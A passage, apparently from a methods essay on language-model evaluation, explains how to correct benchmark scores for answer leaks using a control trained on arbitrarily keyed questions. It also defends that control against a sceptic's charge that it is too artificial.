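Suppose the control scores 25% before training and 28% after easy training. If a leak is the cause, the earlier formula for leaks gives the share f of questions whose answers the model knows as 4%. A model whose true accuracy is a gets a score of

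S = a + f(1 − a), so a = (S − f) / (1 − f)

The easy-trained model's score of 54% on the real questions then corresponds to a true accuracy of 52.1%. The leak added 1.9 points, so the corrected gain is 8.1 points. Subtracting the control's three points instead would give a gain of 7 points.

The control's score before training matters too. If a script marks the correct option for 4% of the questions, the untrained model may benefit as much as the trained one. The control would then score 28% both times, so its gain would be zero even though its score is above chance. The same formula corrects the real scores from 44% and 54% to 41.7% and 52.1%, a true gain of 10.4 points. Subtracting the control's gain of zero leaves the raw gain of 10 points, which is nearly right, but subtracting its 3-point excess over chance would give only 7.

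Both corrections assume that the leaked questions are typical and that the model uses the leak equally well in both experiments. Plain subtraction is better suited to the gain from picking the best checkpoint, because that gain varies little with accuracy. With 3,000 questions and 20 independent, equally good checkpoints, it is about 1.5 points at an accuracy of 25% and 1.7 points at 54%. The experimenter should subtract only when the cause is known and its effect is about the same size in both experiments. If the cause is known, though, removing it and rerunning both experiments is usually better than correcting the scores.

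### Is the control too artificial?

A sceptic could say that nobody expects a language model to predict AES from 160 examples, so the result is known in advance. The sceptic could add that the model's behaviour on arbitrary labels reveals little about how it learns science, and that the computing time would be better used on additional real questions.

The sceptic is right that arbitrary labels give a model nothing meaningful to learn, so the control is not useful for studying how elicitation works. If contamination is the main worry, the experimenter should spend the money on newly written questions first.

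The control is useful for testing the pipeline because its result is known in advance. A leak worth six points looks like success on the real questions but stands out on the keyed ones. Experimenters can also be wrong about which results are certain. Few would have guessed, for example, that random rewards could raise a model's mathematics score by 21 points.

The control also takes little extra work when it reuses the experiment's questions and code. If scores vary little between training runs, one key and 300 questions would detect a leak that adds ten points about 98% of the time, and one that adds five points about 60% of the time. Twenty keys with full-length training runs are harder to justify for a large model, and an experimenter without the compute for them could run the single-key version and report its wide interval. The single-key version can still catch a script that prints the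 answers, which adding more real questions would never reveal.
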